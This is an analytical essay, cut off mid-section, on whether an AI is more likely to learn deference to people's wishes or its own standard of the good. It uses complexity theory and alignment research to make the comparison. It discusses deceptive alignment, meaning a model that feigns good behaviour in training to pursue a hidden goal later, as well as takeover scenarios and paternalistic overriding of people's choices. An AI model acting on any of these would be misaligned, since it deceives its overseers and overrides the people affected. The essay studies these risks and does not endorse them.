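# Pointing at Human Values or Encoding a Standard of the Good: Which Kind of Care Is Simpler for an AI?

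## Two ways of caring about people, and the dispute over which is simpler

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that pursues the goals people intend. Some researchers in the field ask what an AI too capable for people to overrule would have to care about for people to fare well. Two candidates are deferential care, a disposition to help others get what they themselves want or value, and benefactor care, a disposition to do others good by the helper's own standard, whether or not they share it. The two mostly lead to the same acts, since most people want to be fed, healthy and free of pain, but one may be easier to produce than the other. If training tends to produce simple dispositions rather than complicated ones, we should expect the simpler kind of care, and researchers disagree about which kind that is.

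### A refused amputation

The two kinds of care would lead to different treatment in a 1993 English court case. C, a 68-year-old man with schizophrenia, was a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, when doctors found gangrene in his right foot. They put his chance of surviving without an amputation below the knee at no better than 15 per cent, according to The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993). C refused amputation but accepted milder treatment. A helper with benefactor care who believed that staying alive comes first would amputate if it had the power to. A helper with deferential care may argue with C, and may think him foolish, but would treat the foot in a way he accepts.

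The milder treatment worked, but the hospital would not rule out amputating later, so C went to court. Medical witnesses warned that the foot would threaten his life again and that the operation carried a 15 per cent risk of death. Mr Justice Thorpe considered whether C could take in the information about the treatment, believe it, and weigh it to make a choice. He found no proof that C could not, and barred the hospital from amputating without C's written consent.

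C lived, but the example would work as well if he had died. The two kinds of care can lead to different actions even when the helper is right about what is good for the person. Stephen Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, gives the example of parents and their daughter. When she is very young, they may give her protests against a healthy food little or no independent weight and consider only her welfare, but when she comes home in middle age, her wishes should govern. Suppose the parents count her independence among the things that are good for her and still conclude that she would be better off eating her broccoli. Darwall thinks that pressing her would be objectionable whether or not they are right, because it fails to recognise her authority to choose for herself.

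Darwall argued in an earlier book, *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), that a person's good differs from what that person values. People work for causes that will succeed only after they die. If whatever someone valued were a benefit to them, nobody could sacrifice their own interests for something they cared about more, except through weakness of will. So a helper who tracks C's welfare and a helper who tracks what C values are following different things, however much each knows. (Darwall uses "care" for wanting someone's good and "respect" for deference to their will, so deferential care is closer to what he calls respect.) Philosophers call benefactor care "paternalism" when it overrides the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interference with someone against their will, on the claim that it will leave them better off or protect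 them from harm.

What a person says often does not settle what a deferential helper should do, so the helper has to work out what the person values from everything else it knows about them. In 2015 an English hospital trust asked a judge for permission to amputate the foot of Mr B, a 73-year-old man with a severe infection. His long-standing mental illness had left him unable to make the decision himself. If he had been able to, his refusal would have settled the matter, however unwise it was. Because he was not, the judge had to decide what was in his best interests. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, Jackson (2015) started from a strong presumption in favour of staying alive, which is a benefactor's standard. But English law also required him to consider Mr B's past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence Mr B if he could decide. The judge talked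 with Mr B in his hospital room for over an hour and then refused the trust permission to operate against Mr B's wishes.

### Knowing what someone wants and being moved by it

In an AI, that knowledge would be part of its world model, which is what the system has learned about the world, including what people want. Nobody has to enter these facts by hand. For example, a language model will be better at continuing a tenant's letter to a landlord if it has learned that the tenant wants the boiler fixed and doesn't want to be evicted for asking.

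Such knowledge doesn't determine what the system will do with it. A swindler and a good nurse may understand an old man's hopes equally well. Darwall's distinction between empathy and sympathy similarly separates understanding people from caring about them in human psychology. Empathy, as Darwall uses the word, is imagining how things look from another person's standpoint. Someone who empathises with a deeply depressed woman learns about her by imagining how worthless she feels. Sympathy is felt from the perspective of somebody who cares about her, to whom she matters a great deal, and it provides a reason to help her.

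Much of the worry about AI concerns this second part. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation known for its pessimism about advanced AI, wrote that horses outlasted their economic usefulness because some people like having them around. An AI that cared about humans in a similar way would not kill them, he wrote, but nobody yet knows how to make one care. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI with a brain-like design might acquire social motives, likewise treats the code that would produce good motives as an unsolved problem. Neither argues that the AI would fail to understand people.

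### The exchange between Christiano and Soares

In 2023 Soares published an essay, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, in which he argued that a broad, inclusive concern for other minds is one of the things humans happen to value, and that an AI would not come to share it just by being intelligent. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments, and a long argument followed. A later forum post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, reprints most of it with the speakers' names.

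Christiano objected to an implication he saw in the thesis, not to the thesis as stated. He thought it implied that an AI which took power would care so little about humans that it would simply use them for atoms. He and Soares disagreed about whether an AI that had taken power would leave humans anything. Both were pessimistic about takeover itself. Christiano thought it would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people and should be strongly avoided, and Soares described his own beliefs as extreme.

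Christiano argued from how people treat animals. Humans care slightly about real cows getting what they want, and don't just enjoy the look of cows, which something cow-shaped could satisfy better. He guessed that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. An AI that spent even a trillionth this way could make a trivial effort to help a weak species it met, and that might be enough for humans. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to him to put about 90 per cent probability on an AI spending less than a trillionth. He found this confidence striking, since by his guess the only intelligent species anyone has observed would spend more than a million times that share.

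He had two further reasons. A mind with many assorted preferences has many chances for one of them to be a concern for others. Acting on such a small concern also uses almost none of the mind's resources, so there is hardly any selection pressure against it. Whether an AI ends up with this concern depends mostly on the inductive biases of training, the tendencies that make a learning process settle on one solution when several would do equally well. Simplicity matters here because one of these biases is towards simple solutions.

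The obvious objection is that humans chose to ask about kindness because they are kind themselves, and any evolved species might mistake its own quirks for common traits. Christiano replied that this would be a fair complaint if humans predicted that AIs will like art because humans do, since they would be asking about art only because of their own peculiarity. But any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will be kind to it, so the question wasn't chosen to suit humans. Christiano acknowledged that humans are still a sample of one, but he thought this single observation was stronger evidence than any armchair argument that kindness must be rare.

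Yudkowsky had listed accidents of human history that produced kindness, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thought the list supported his own side. If ten unrelated accidents each push towards kindness, other minds will probably have had different accidents with the same effect. AI systems, for instance, learn by imitating humans, and their makers expect them at least to appear kind. He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas training continues to shape an AI as it becomes clever, and could eventually remove kindness that was not useful. He thought this would happen only if kindness significantly hurt the AI's performance on its training tasks.

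Soares replied that "kindness" had too many other associations and proposed "pseudokindness" for what Christiano had described, which is giving some weight to the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. He conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that the humans then alive would have an enjoyable future. But an AI could interpret those preferences in many ways. It might go by what people say, what their choices reveal, or their extrapolated volition, which is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished to be. Soares thought few of the many possible versions would turn out well for humans, and that an AI had no particular reason to choose one of those. He also doubted that humans are pseudokind, since they would be tempted to improve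 a weaker species instead of granting its wishes.

Christiano thought this made ordinary decency sound as if it required great precision. In his view, people who try to help some creatures and find that the creatures hate the help will usually try something else. They ask, and they can rely on ideas about autonomy and self-determination, so they can avoid murder without computing an extrapolated volition. Soares had in mind a slower failure, in which creatures without very consistent preferences might agree to each step and end up somewhere they would never have endorsed at the start. A helper who checked only for present objections would miss this.

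Soares wrote that the argument made him lean somewhat more towards an AI keeping existing humans and warping them in some direction it preferred, rather than killing them. He thought Christiano's case plausibly supported odds of at least 1 in 1000 for that outcome. He guessed that they disagreed because Christiano saw the human way of caring about others' preferences as particularly "simple" or "natural". If it was, the complaint about targets drawn around arrows would lose its force. Soares could see that argument working for an AI that grants every wish within a budget, but he was much more sceptical about one that does right by people in a way they would find reasonable.

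### "Simple" and "natural"

Soares used "natural" and "simple" together, but the two claims need different evidence. A disposition is natural if the circumstances in which minds grow up commonly lead to it. In an earlier post, *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares had argued against one such view, that a young mind rewarded for playing nicely with other agents and penalised for crossing them might commonly take respect for others' desires into its core goals. A disposition is simple if it has a short description, which doesn't depend on the mind's upbringing. Christiano's comments relied mostly on the human example and the number of routes to kindness. The word "simple" is Soares's, and Christiano had not developed an argument from simplicity.

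There is also a case that deferential care is the more complicated kind, since a benefactor's standard can be very crude. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes describes an AI that wants people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, and which, with nothing else to restrain it, might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He would add a second motive that includes respect for other people's preferences, but he finds it "squishy and slippery" compared with the first. He also suspects that concepts such as manipulation, which an AI would need in order to leave people's preferences alone, have no clean definition.

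Oliver Habryka, who joined the 2023 argument, made a related point when he called the phrase "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" deceptively simple. He expected "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" all to look like confused concepts to a mind that understood the world better. If he is right, applying the phrase requires many choices about what those four words mean, and a more intelligent AI might make those choices differently from the people who wrote it.

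Yudkowsky and Soares return to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still hold that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and they do not expect present methods to hit it. But they concede in a footnote that it would be enough for an AI's goal to "point at" humanity and what humans are trying to do, without listing everything humans value and weighting each item properly. They call this hard, but not as hard as completing moral philosophy and permanently fixing the answer.

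### The reply in four premises

The footnote contains the main idea of the reply to those who think deferential care the more complex kind. A pointer is the part of a goal that refers to something already represented in the world model instead of spelling it out. Wills work this way. One that leaves a house "to my eldest daughter" does not describe her, and the phrase can be short because the executor is able to find out who she is. Set out in steps, the reply runs:

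1. A capable model already represents what people want.
2. A goal that refers to this representation costs only the reference.
3. A benefactor's standard of the good has to be spelled out.
4. Shorter dispositions are likelier to arise than longer ones.

If all four are true, deferential care is more likely to arise than benefactor care. This argument is a reconstruction from several authors, and neither Christiano nor Soares makes the whole argument.

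Soares came close to granting the first premise, at least for very capable systems, when he wrote that the trouble was not that an AI would be unable to solve the philosophical problems correctly by human standards. Without this premise, the pointer would have nothing to refer to, so the goal would have to contain a full description of what humans want, and deferential care would be by far the longer disposition.

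The footnote by Yudkowsky and Soares is the nearest source for the second and third premises, but it supports them only in part. Pointing does avoid the list, but they add that an AI will probably need many value-laden concepts to care about the right beings and read their aims correctly. Each of these concepts would lengthen the reference. The third premise also has a separate weakness. A model that has learned from people's writings what they want has presumably also learned what they have written about welfare and the good life, and a benefactor might be able to refer to that just as briefly.

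The fourth premise says that a kind of caring with a shorter description is more likely to arise. Soares's guess about the crux assumes something like this, since the simplicity of a kind of caring would affect whether AIs will have it only if simpler things arose more often. How much more often depends on the training process and on the difference in length, which one could in principle measure in bits.

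## How to measure the simplicity of a goal

The usual way to count those bits is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. If we choose a programming language and write the goal g as a string of symbols, K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints that string and stops. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

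No general procedure computes K. A 400-bit program that prints g proves that K(g) is at most 400 bits, but no method can establish in every case that there isn't a shorter program. So the figures people give for real goals are upper bounds or guesses, and experimenters use a compression algorithm to approximate K.

The reply about pointers concerns a different quantity, the conditional complexity K(g | M). This is the length of the shortest program that prints g when given the world model M as input, without counting the length of M. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) calls such a program a "generalized pointer" and uses *Hamlet* as its example. Someone who has nothing needs the full text of the play, which is well over a hundred thousand characters. A reader with the software to unpack it can use a compressed file, and a reader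 with an internet connection can use a one-line download command. Someone who has memorised the play needs only the fourteen characters of "Text of Hamlet".

The two quantities are related by an inequality, in which c is a constant that depends on neither g nor M:

K(g) ≤ K(M) + K(g | M) + c

One way to describe a goal from scratch is to describe the whole world model M and then specify where the goal is in it. K(g) can therefore be enormous while K(g | M) is tiny, so human values may be complicated even if a pointer to them is short. K(g | M) is the better measure for the dispute about care, because a capable system has to learn M whatever it cares about.

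### The choice of language

Both quantities depend on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if a translator comes first, so the two values of K differ by at most the length of a translator. This is the invariance theorem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that it guarantees little, although people often cite it as a reason not to worry about the language. For two fixed languages, the difference in K per symbol approaches zero as the string gets longer, but for any given string, some pairs of languages give values of K that differ by as much as one likes.

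A comparison between deferential and benefactor care involves two particular goals, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same result in every language. Suppose one language has a single-symbol command for "whatever this person wants" and another has one for "this person's welfare". Deference is shorter in the first language and benefaction is shorter in the second. A translator between them might take a few hundred bits, which is negligible compared with a long record of data but could be more than the difference in length between two pointers.

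One could pick the language to match what training tends to produce. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any probability distribution can serve as a measure of simplicity if each outcome of probability p gets a code word of about log2(1/p) bits, so that more likely outcomes have shorter codes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" in *Scheming AIs*, his 2023 report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training to gain power. The premise that dispositions with shorter descriptions are more likely to arise would then be true by definition, and would not help predict which kind of care an AI will have.

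Ebtekar and colleagues would replace absolute simplicity with a measure of how accessible something is from a given "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has. For a goal inside a trained network, the obvious vantage point is what the network has learned. This choice removes some of the arbitrariness, since a concept the network often uses will take less information to specify than one it lacks. But someone still has to decide how a goal draws on the world model, because a network doesn't read its world model the way a program reads a file.

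Carlsmith contrasts two measures of simplicity. One is how long the code would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The other is how many parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, the network uses for the algorithm. He admits that the parameter count is hazy and that he isn't sure exactly how to interpret it. But it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of language, and a network really does have a limited number of parameters. If it uses fewer of them for its goal, it has more left for other things that earn reward, which Carlsmith finds the most convincing reason to expect simple goals.

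The two measures are mathematically close in at least one kind of network. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers networks that run the same layers in a loop and store their weights (the parameters on their connections) at a fixed precision. The smallest total weight such a network needs to compute a function f, in units of the smallest nonzero weight the precision allows, approaches K(f) / log2 K(f) as K(f) grows. A function with a complexity of a million bits would need roughly 50,000 units. The logarithm appears because the choice of which connections have nonzero weights also carries information. The theorem doesn't establish whether training finds the network with the smallest total weight.

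### Three goals that look the same in training

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, made the best-known comparison of this kind in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He imagined three models that understand exactly what their designers want and always do it during training. The first has the designers' aims written into it in full. The second wants to find out what the designers want and do that. The third has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and behaves well because it expects that misbehaving in training would prevent it from pursuing that goal later. Hubinger borrowed an analogy from his colleague Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has God's own values, Martin Luther because he is devoted to working out what it says, and Blaise Pascal because he doesn't want to go to hell.

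Hubinger divides each model into a world model, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself, though he doesn't think real networks will look quite like this. All three models need the same world model and much the same procedure, since the tasks are too hard to do without them, so any difference in description length must come from the goals. The first model's goal has to describe the designers' aims in full. The second model's goal needs only the shortest reference that always leads to what the designers want. The third model can have any long-term goal, so it needs only the shortest one. As the designers' aims become more complicated, the first two goals get longer, while the third stays the same.

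So the pointer is simpler than the full encoding, and the unrelated goal is simpler than both. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a preference for simplicity will produce deferential care, because a bias strong enough to favour deference over benefaction may favour no care at all. Suppose that the full encoding takes 10,000 bits, the pointer 40 and the gold coins 15, and that each extra bit halves a goal's chances. The pointer is then overwhelmingly more likely than the full encoding, but the gold coins are 2^25, or about 33 million, times more likely than the pointer.

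Hubinger's second model comes close to deferential care and his first resembles benefactor care, though he wasn't comparing the two. The first model acts on a standard it contains, which it would keep if the designers changed their minds, but that standard is a copy of theirs. A benefactor with a standard as crude as "more pleasure" could have a far shorter description, and Hubinger's ranking gives no reason to think that a pointer's would be shorter still.

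Hubinger did not think the pointer would be easy to get right. It might refer to whatever the person in a certain chair says, whatever Bob, the head of the company, says, or the contents of a certain computer. A model with the wrong reference will go on following it even after learning that it is wrong. He also said that the unrelated goal loses some of its advantage if training favours quick computation as well as short descriptions. A model that wants gold coins has to keep working out that it had better do what its designers want. A model with the designers' aims built in just acts on them, and one with a pointer only has to do a little work to look them up.

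Comparing the shortest goal of each kind can also mislead, because there may be many more goals of one kind than of another. Hubinger made this argument in the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Suppose the shortest aligned goal takes 30 bits to specify, while specifying that a goal concerns the long run takes 10 bits and specifying which long-run goal it is takes another 40. Any single long-run goal then takes 50 bits, so it is less likely than the aligned one. But training can produce any of them, and specifying only that a goal is one of them takes 10 bits, so together they are 2^20, or about a million, times likelier than the aligned goal.

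The same arithmetic applies to care. A benefactor could hold any of a great many standards of the good. If each were 20 bits longer than the pointer, but a million of them led to acceptable behaviour in training, the two kinds of care would be about equally likely. Applying the premise about shorter dispositions therefore requires comparing everything that counts as deferential with everything that counts as benefaction, rather than the length of one typical example of each.

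### Is fifty bits a lot?

Carlsmith tried to quantify these differences. He reasoned that models such as GPT-4 represent a very large number of human concepts with something like a trillion parameters. If at most 1 per cent of those parameters, 10 billion, go to concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, then honesty takes at most a million parameters. He considered this a conservative estimate. A model whose goal took one parameter instead of the million for honesty would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of its capacity.

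Even this overstates the saving, because a model that fakes good behaviour needs the concept of honesty too. The relevant measure is how many extra parameters a model needs to pursue something it already understands. Carlsmith's example is "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things, which probably takes more parameters to represent than pleasure does. But once a model has both concepts, it isn't clear why aiming at wabi-sabi should take more parameters than aiming at pleasure. If the goal amounts to "go for that", the instruction is equally short for both.

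Carlsmith considers one way in which some concepts might take more bits to point to than others. In his example, a model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, with the simple ones first, so that pleasure is number 15 and wabi-sabi is number 125,355. Writing the first number takes 4 bits and writing the second takes 17. Nobody knows whether networks store concepts in anything like this order, but the number of concepts limits how long the average pointer has to be. If a model had 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, each could have its own string of 50 bits, so an efficient code would need no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a goal with an average pointer would need at most 50 more parameters than the simplest possible goal. That is one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model, and Carlsmith concludes that the differences are probably very small.

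Whether a 50-bit difference in length is small depends on how training favors shorter goals. If shorter goals do better because they leave more parameters for other tasks, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion is negligible, and almost anything else about the goal will matter more. But if training picks a goal of K bits with probability proportional to 2^-K, a goal that is 50 bits longer is 2^50 (about 10^15) times less likely. The bias could also fall between these cases, with probability proportional to 2^-αK, where α is below 1 and measures the strength of the bias.

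| Strength of the bias (α) | Odds in favour of a goal that is 50 bits shorter |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 10^15 to 1 |
| 0.5 | about 34 million to 1 |
| 0.1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 to 1 |

Training data can outweigh even the top row. Suppose two goals require different actions in one case out of a thousand, and training rejects any model that gets a case wrong. The wrong goal survives m randomly chosen cases with probability 0.999^m, which falls to 2^-50 after about 35,000 cases. Large models are trained on far more than that. Deferential and benefactor care differ when somebody refuses help that would do them good, as C refused the amputation, so a moderate number of examples like his could determine which goal a model learns, regardless of which is shorter.

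Simplicity matters only when choosing between goals that fit the training examples equally well. Hubinger's third model is troublesome because it is assumed to behave perfectly in every training case, so adding more cases can't reduce its 25-bit lead over the pointer. The lead also remains wherever graders can't tell a deferential answer from a benefactor's.

### Do networks favour simple functions?

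Some bias is unavoidable, because data never determine what to do in new cases. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, a learner is looking for a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and knows that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic modulo 19, fit the data equally well, but the first sends 0 to 0 and the second sends 0 to 9. Most people would bet on the first.

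Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2020) compared two ways of finding a network that fits its training data. The first was stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce errors. The second was to draw parameters at random many times and keep only the networks that fit. Both methods arrived at a given function with roughly the same probability. This suggests that much of the bias is there before training starts, because far more settings of the parameters produce some functions than others.

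Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias toward simple functions in small networks that took seven binary inputs and answered yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew parameters at random 100 million times, recorded which function each draw produced, and estimated each function's complexity, K, by compressing its list of 128 answers. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^-K. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two trends cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one.

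The researchers also weakened the bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. The altered networks still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but that wasn't enough to offset how quickly the number of functions grows with complexity. When the true function was simple, the altered networks trained on 64 of the inputs did much worse on the other 64 than the ordinary networks did. A learner with no bias at all did no better than chance. The researchers saw a similar pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, though they had to use a cruder measure of complexity there.

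These experiments make the top row of the table somewhat more plausible, but they used a system far smaller than the AIs in dispute. No function in that system needs much more than 128 bits, so a difference of 50 bits is large. The function that a trillion-parameter language model computes could need something like a trillion bits. For 50 bits to decide between two such functions at the full rate, the exponential rule would have to hold to about one part in 20 billion, and nobody has tested it nearly that precisely. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training method introduces.

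The evidence from other architectures is mixed. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes transformers, the type of network behind language models, with such an extreme bias towards simple functions that researchers could construct noisy data sets they failed to learn. It also describes networks researchers have built to prefer complicated functions, so the bias depends on the design. Musat looked for a rule like 2^-K in very wide looped networks with random weights and found signs against it. When he drew all the weights independently from one distribution, either almost none of the networks had small weights or almost all never produced any output. His theorem about the best network for each function doesn't carry over to how often random networks compute it.

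It is also unclear which kind of simplicity the bias favours. Belrose and Pope argue that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A model that behaves well until it notices a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving would change its behaviour drastically in response to a small change in input. By this measure Hubinger's third model, the simplest of his three, looks complicated. Carlsmith doubts that the reason for expecting simple beliefs also applies to goals. If simple functions do well because patterns in the real world tend to be simple, that explains why a network should have simple beliefs. It doesn't explain why the network should have simple goals, because there are no true goals for them to match (unless some form of moral realism is right).

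Carlsmith also considers what would happen if training selected very hard for short goals and the order in which a model learned things didn't matter. A model trained to collect gold coins might then end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, just because hydrogen was the simplest thing in its world model to want. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and it seems more likely that a model will come to care about something that mattered during training. That would help deferential care if training is full of people saying what they want, but mostly because of what the training contained rather than because the pointer is short.

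Hubinger's talk included a second scenario, in which the order of learning does matter. A model first learns rough stand-ins for its designers' aims, such as a detector that mostly finds gold coins. Its world model improves faster than the stand-ins do, and eventually contains more information about what the designers want than the model's behaviour reflects. Replacing the stand-ins with a pointer to that information then improves performance at once, an advantage that doesn't come from the pointer's length. But turning the stand-ins into long-term goals brings the same improvement, because the model will then use all of that information to appear well behaved. Hubinger thought this was the easier change to make.

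### The missing slot

All of these comparisons assume that a network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope call this a "goal slot" and don't expect training to produce one, because training a whole network for its task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a fully separate goal is inefficient because the network would have to retain knowledge that only other goals require and pass up shortcuts that work for its own. In Belrose and Pope's view, a network learns a large collection of habits triggered by different situations, and people say it has a goal when that is a compact way to describe what it does.

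They argue that the assumption would fail even if the system contained an explicit objective. A hospital program might, for example, use a language model to generate surgical plans, score each one for the risk of a malpractice suit, and pick the plan with the lowest score. Its objective seems to be to avoid lawsuits, but its behaviour depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to suggest. If the program considers an enormous number of plans, the one it picks will probably exploit a flaw in the scoring, such as a plan that tells staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. One could therefore predict little about how the hospital will treat its patients from the length of the scoring rule.

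In his reply, Carlsmith used an example from ordinary human behaviour. He buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there. He has that goal in mind and can see how the ticket serves it, so an explanation of the purchase that left out the goal would be incomplete. He thinks that if AIs become as good at planning as strategic people, their goals will be real enough to reason about. His report had assumed from the start that models would be goal-directed, but it had also allowed that their goals might be messy. In that case, the reasoning needed to fake good behaviour might take up parameters of its own, and the models would differ in more than their goals.

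Hubinger defended the mathematics because he thought people make counting mistakes without it. He said that the simple picture of a world model, a search procedure and an objective was unrealistic but good enough to expose those mistakes. Belrose and Pope's side answered that a theory about abstract computers has no clear bearing on neural networks, and that a wrong formalism is worse than none. Hubinger agreed that applying such theory to real systems is fraught, and said he had turned to experiments.

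The objection applies roughly equally to Hubinger's ranking and to the reply about pointers, and weakens both. If the model has no slot for a goal, neither "gold coins" nor "whatever they want" is stored there as a short string. A concept the model already has could still come to guide what it does. Carlsmith thinks training may be able to reuse the parameters that represent a concept for this purpose, adding little complexity. That claim doesn't depend on a slot or a choice of programming language, and researchers can test it on a trained model by measuring how much of the network has to change before its behaviour follows the concept.

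## How small a change redirects a language model

Such a measurement makes sense only if the model already has the concept. There is fairly good evidence that language models know what people in general want and approve of, and weaker evidence that they know this about particular individuals.

### What models know about human judgements

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested what pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, know about human judgements without giving them any examples. They had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, compare about 2,000 pairs of chatbot replies by labelling the claim "reply A is more helpful and harmless than reply B" as true or false. The procedure starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It mostly keeps changes that make the labels easier for the model to predict from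 one another, and it rules out contradictions such as rating A above B and B above A.

The researchers then trained the model on its own labels and tested it on 933 new pairs of replies. Its choices matched the majority vote of four people 68.0 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent when the same model was trained on crowdworkers' labels and 50 per cent for guessing. These figures look low partly because people often disagree about which of two replies is better. On questions about common misconceptions, which have right answers, the model was right 90.9 per cent of the time after training on its own labels and 92.0 per cent after training on correct ones.

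Asking the pretrained model directly often gave results no better than chance. The knowledge was in the model, but it didn't determine the answers until the researchers searched for it and trained on the result. They also tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and used the resulting labels to train an assistant. A scoring model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. This assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

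The search is closely related to conditional complexity. If sets of labels get shorter codes when the pretrained model assigns them higher probability, the most coherent set has the shortest description given the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) uses this equivalence to analyse several such methods. Wen and colleagues were in effect looking for a short way to sort the replies given what Llama had learned, and the one they found matched people's verdicts slightly better than the crowdworkers' labels did. This supports the premise that a short description is enough to refer to something the model already represents. In this case the reference was the phrase "more helpful and harmless", which appeared in every item, and the rest came from what Llama had already learned.

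The method failed when the researchers tested it on a made-up personal preference. They pretended to love poems about the sun, built pairs in which only one poem mentioned it, and had the model judge which poem was better. The model did no better than chance, because its idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The researchers could have explained their preference in one sentence, but the method doesn't allow that. A deferential helper would often have the same problem. A model that knew only what patients usually want might well have predicted that C would agree to the amputation.

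Models can infer some things about individuals from their writing. After training on its own labels, Llama could tell which of two blog posts was by a man and which by a woman about 80 per cent of the time. Five human annotators managed 60 per cent. A writer's sex is very different from what the writer wants, but the result suggests that models can infer more from people's writing than other people notice.

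### The price in bits

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured something very close to K(g | M). They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. To get upper bounds on this length, they wrote many programs and recorded each one's length and score. Some contained a compressed prompt, others contained compressed examples to train on, and the longest contained adjustments to the model's parameters.

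The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest of them, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3, to 72.2 per cent. Raising it further, to 78.4 per cent, took about 1.2 million bits. A smaller model, SmolLM3, reached its best score only with a program of 50 billion bits, which is roughly enough to store a new value for each of its 3 billion parameters.

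The length of a pointer depends on how accurate it has to be. If care resembles mathematics, a rough tendency to do what people want might take a few hundred bytes, and getting most of the remaining cases right might take hundreds of times more. The study didn't test any values. The closest it came to testing deference was a benchmark for following simple instructions, such as a word limit, on which the pretrained models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best performance.

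Models that their developers had trained further needed far shorter programs, and their scores hardly improved beyond about 10,000 bits. But that further training had included the training data for both the mathematics problems and the instructions, so the models probably already held some of the information that a longer pointer would have had to supply.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller change that works. They froze a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained only a handful of new numbers. Random matrices, which were not trained, spread the effect of these numbers across the network's layers. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised accuracy on the same school problems from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. Larger models needed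 smaller changes to get most of the possible improvement, as we would expect if they already contain more of what the task requires.

This worked only with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem and receives a reward if the answer is right. When the researchers had the model imitate written solutions instead, training 13 numbers brought its score only to 83 per cent, and training 120 brought it to 84. They suggest that imitation wastes capacity because nothing in a written solution marks which features matter, so the model has to store them all. A reward carries very little information, all of it about whether the answer was right.

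The figure of 26 bytes also excludes the training needed to find them. The model went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each, so it received up to 90,000 one-bit rewards to set 208 bits. The change may also have taught it less than the first comparison suggests. Morris and colleagues report that the untrained model scored 88 per cent on these problems in a second set of tests, so part of the 15-point gain probably came from how they ran the first test. Harder problems give better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2.

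### One sentence about humanity

Mathematics is a skill, and a model could get better at it without coming to care about anything. Experiments on character are more relevant to the dispute, but most report how much training data was used, not how many bits of the network changed.

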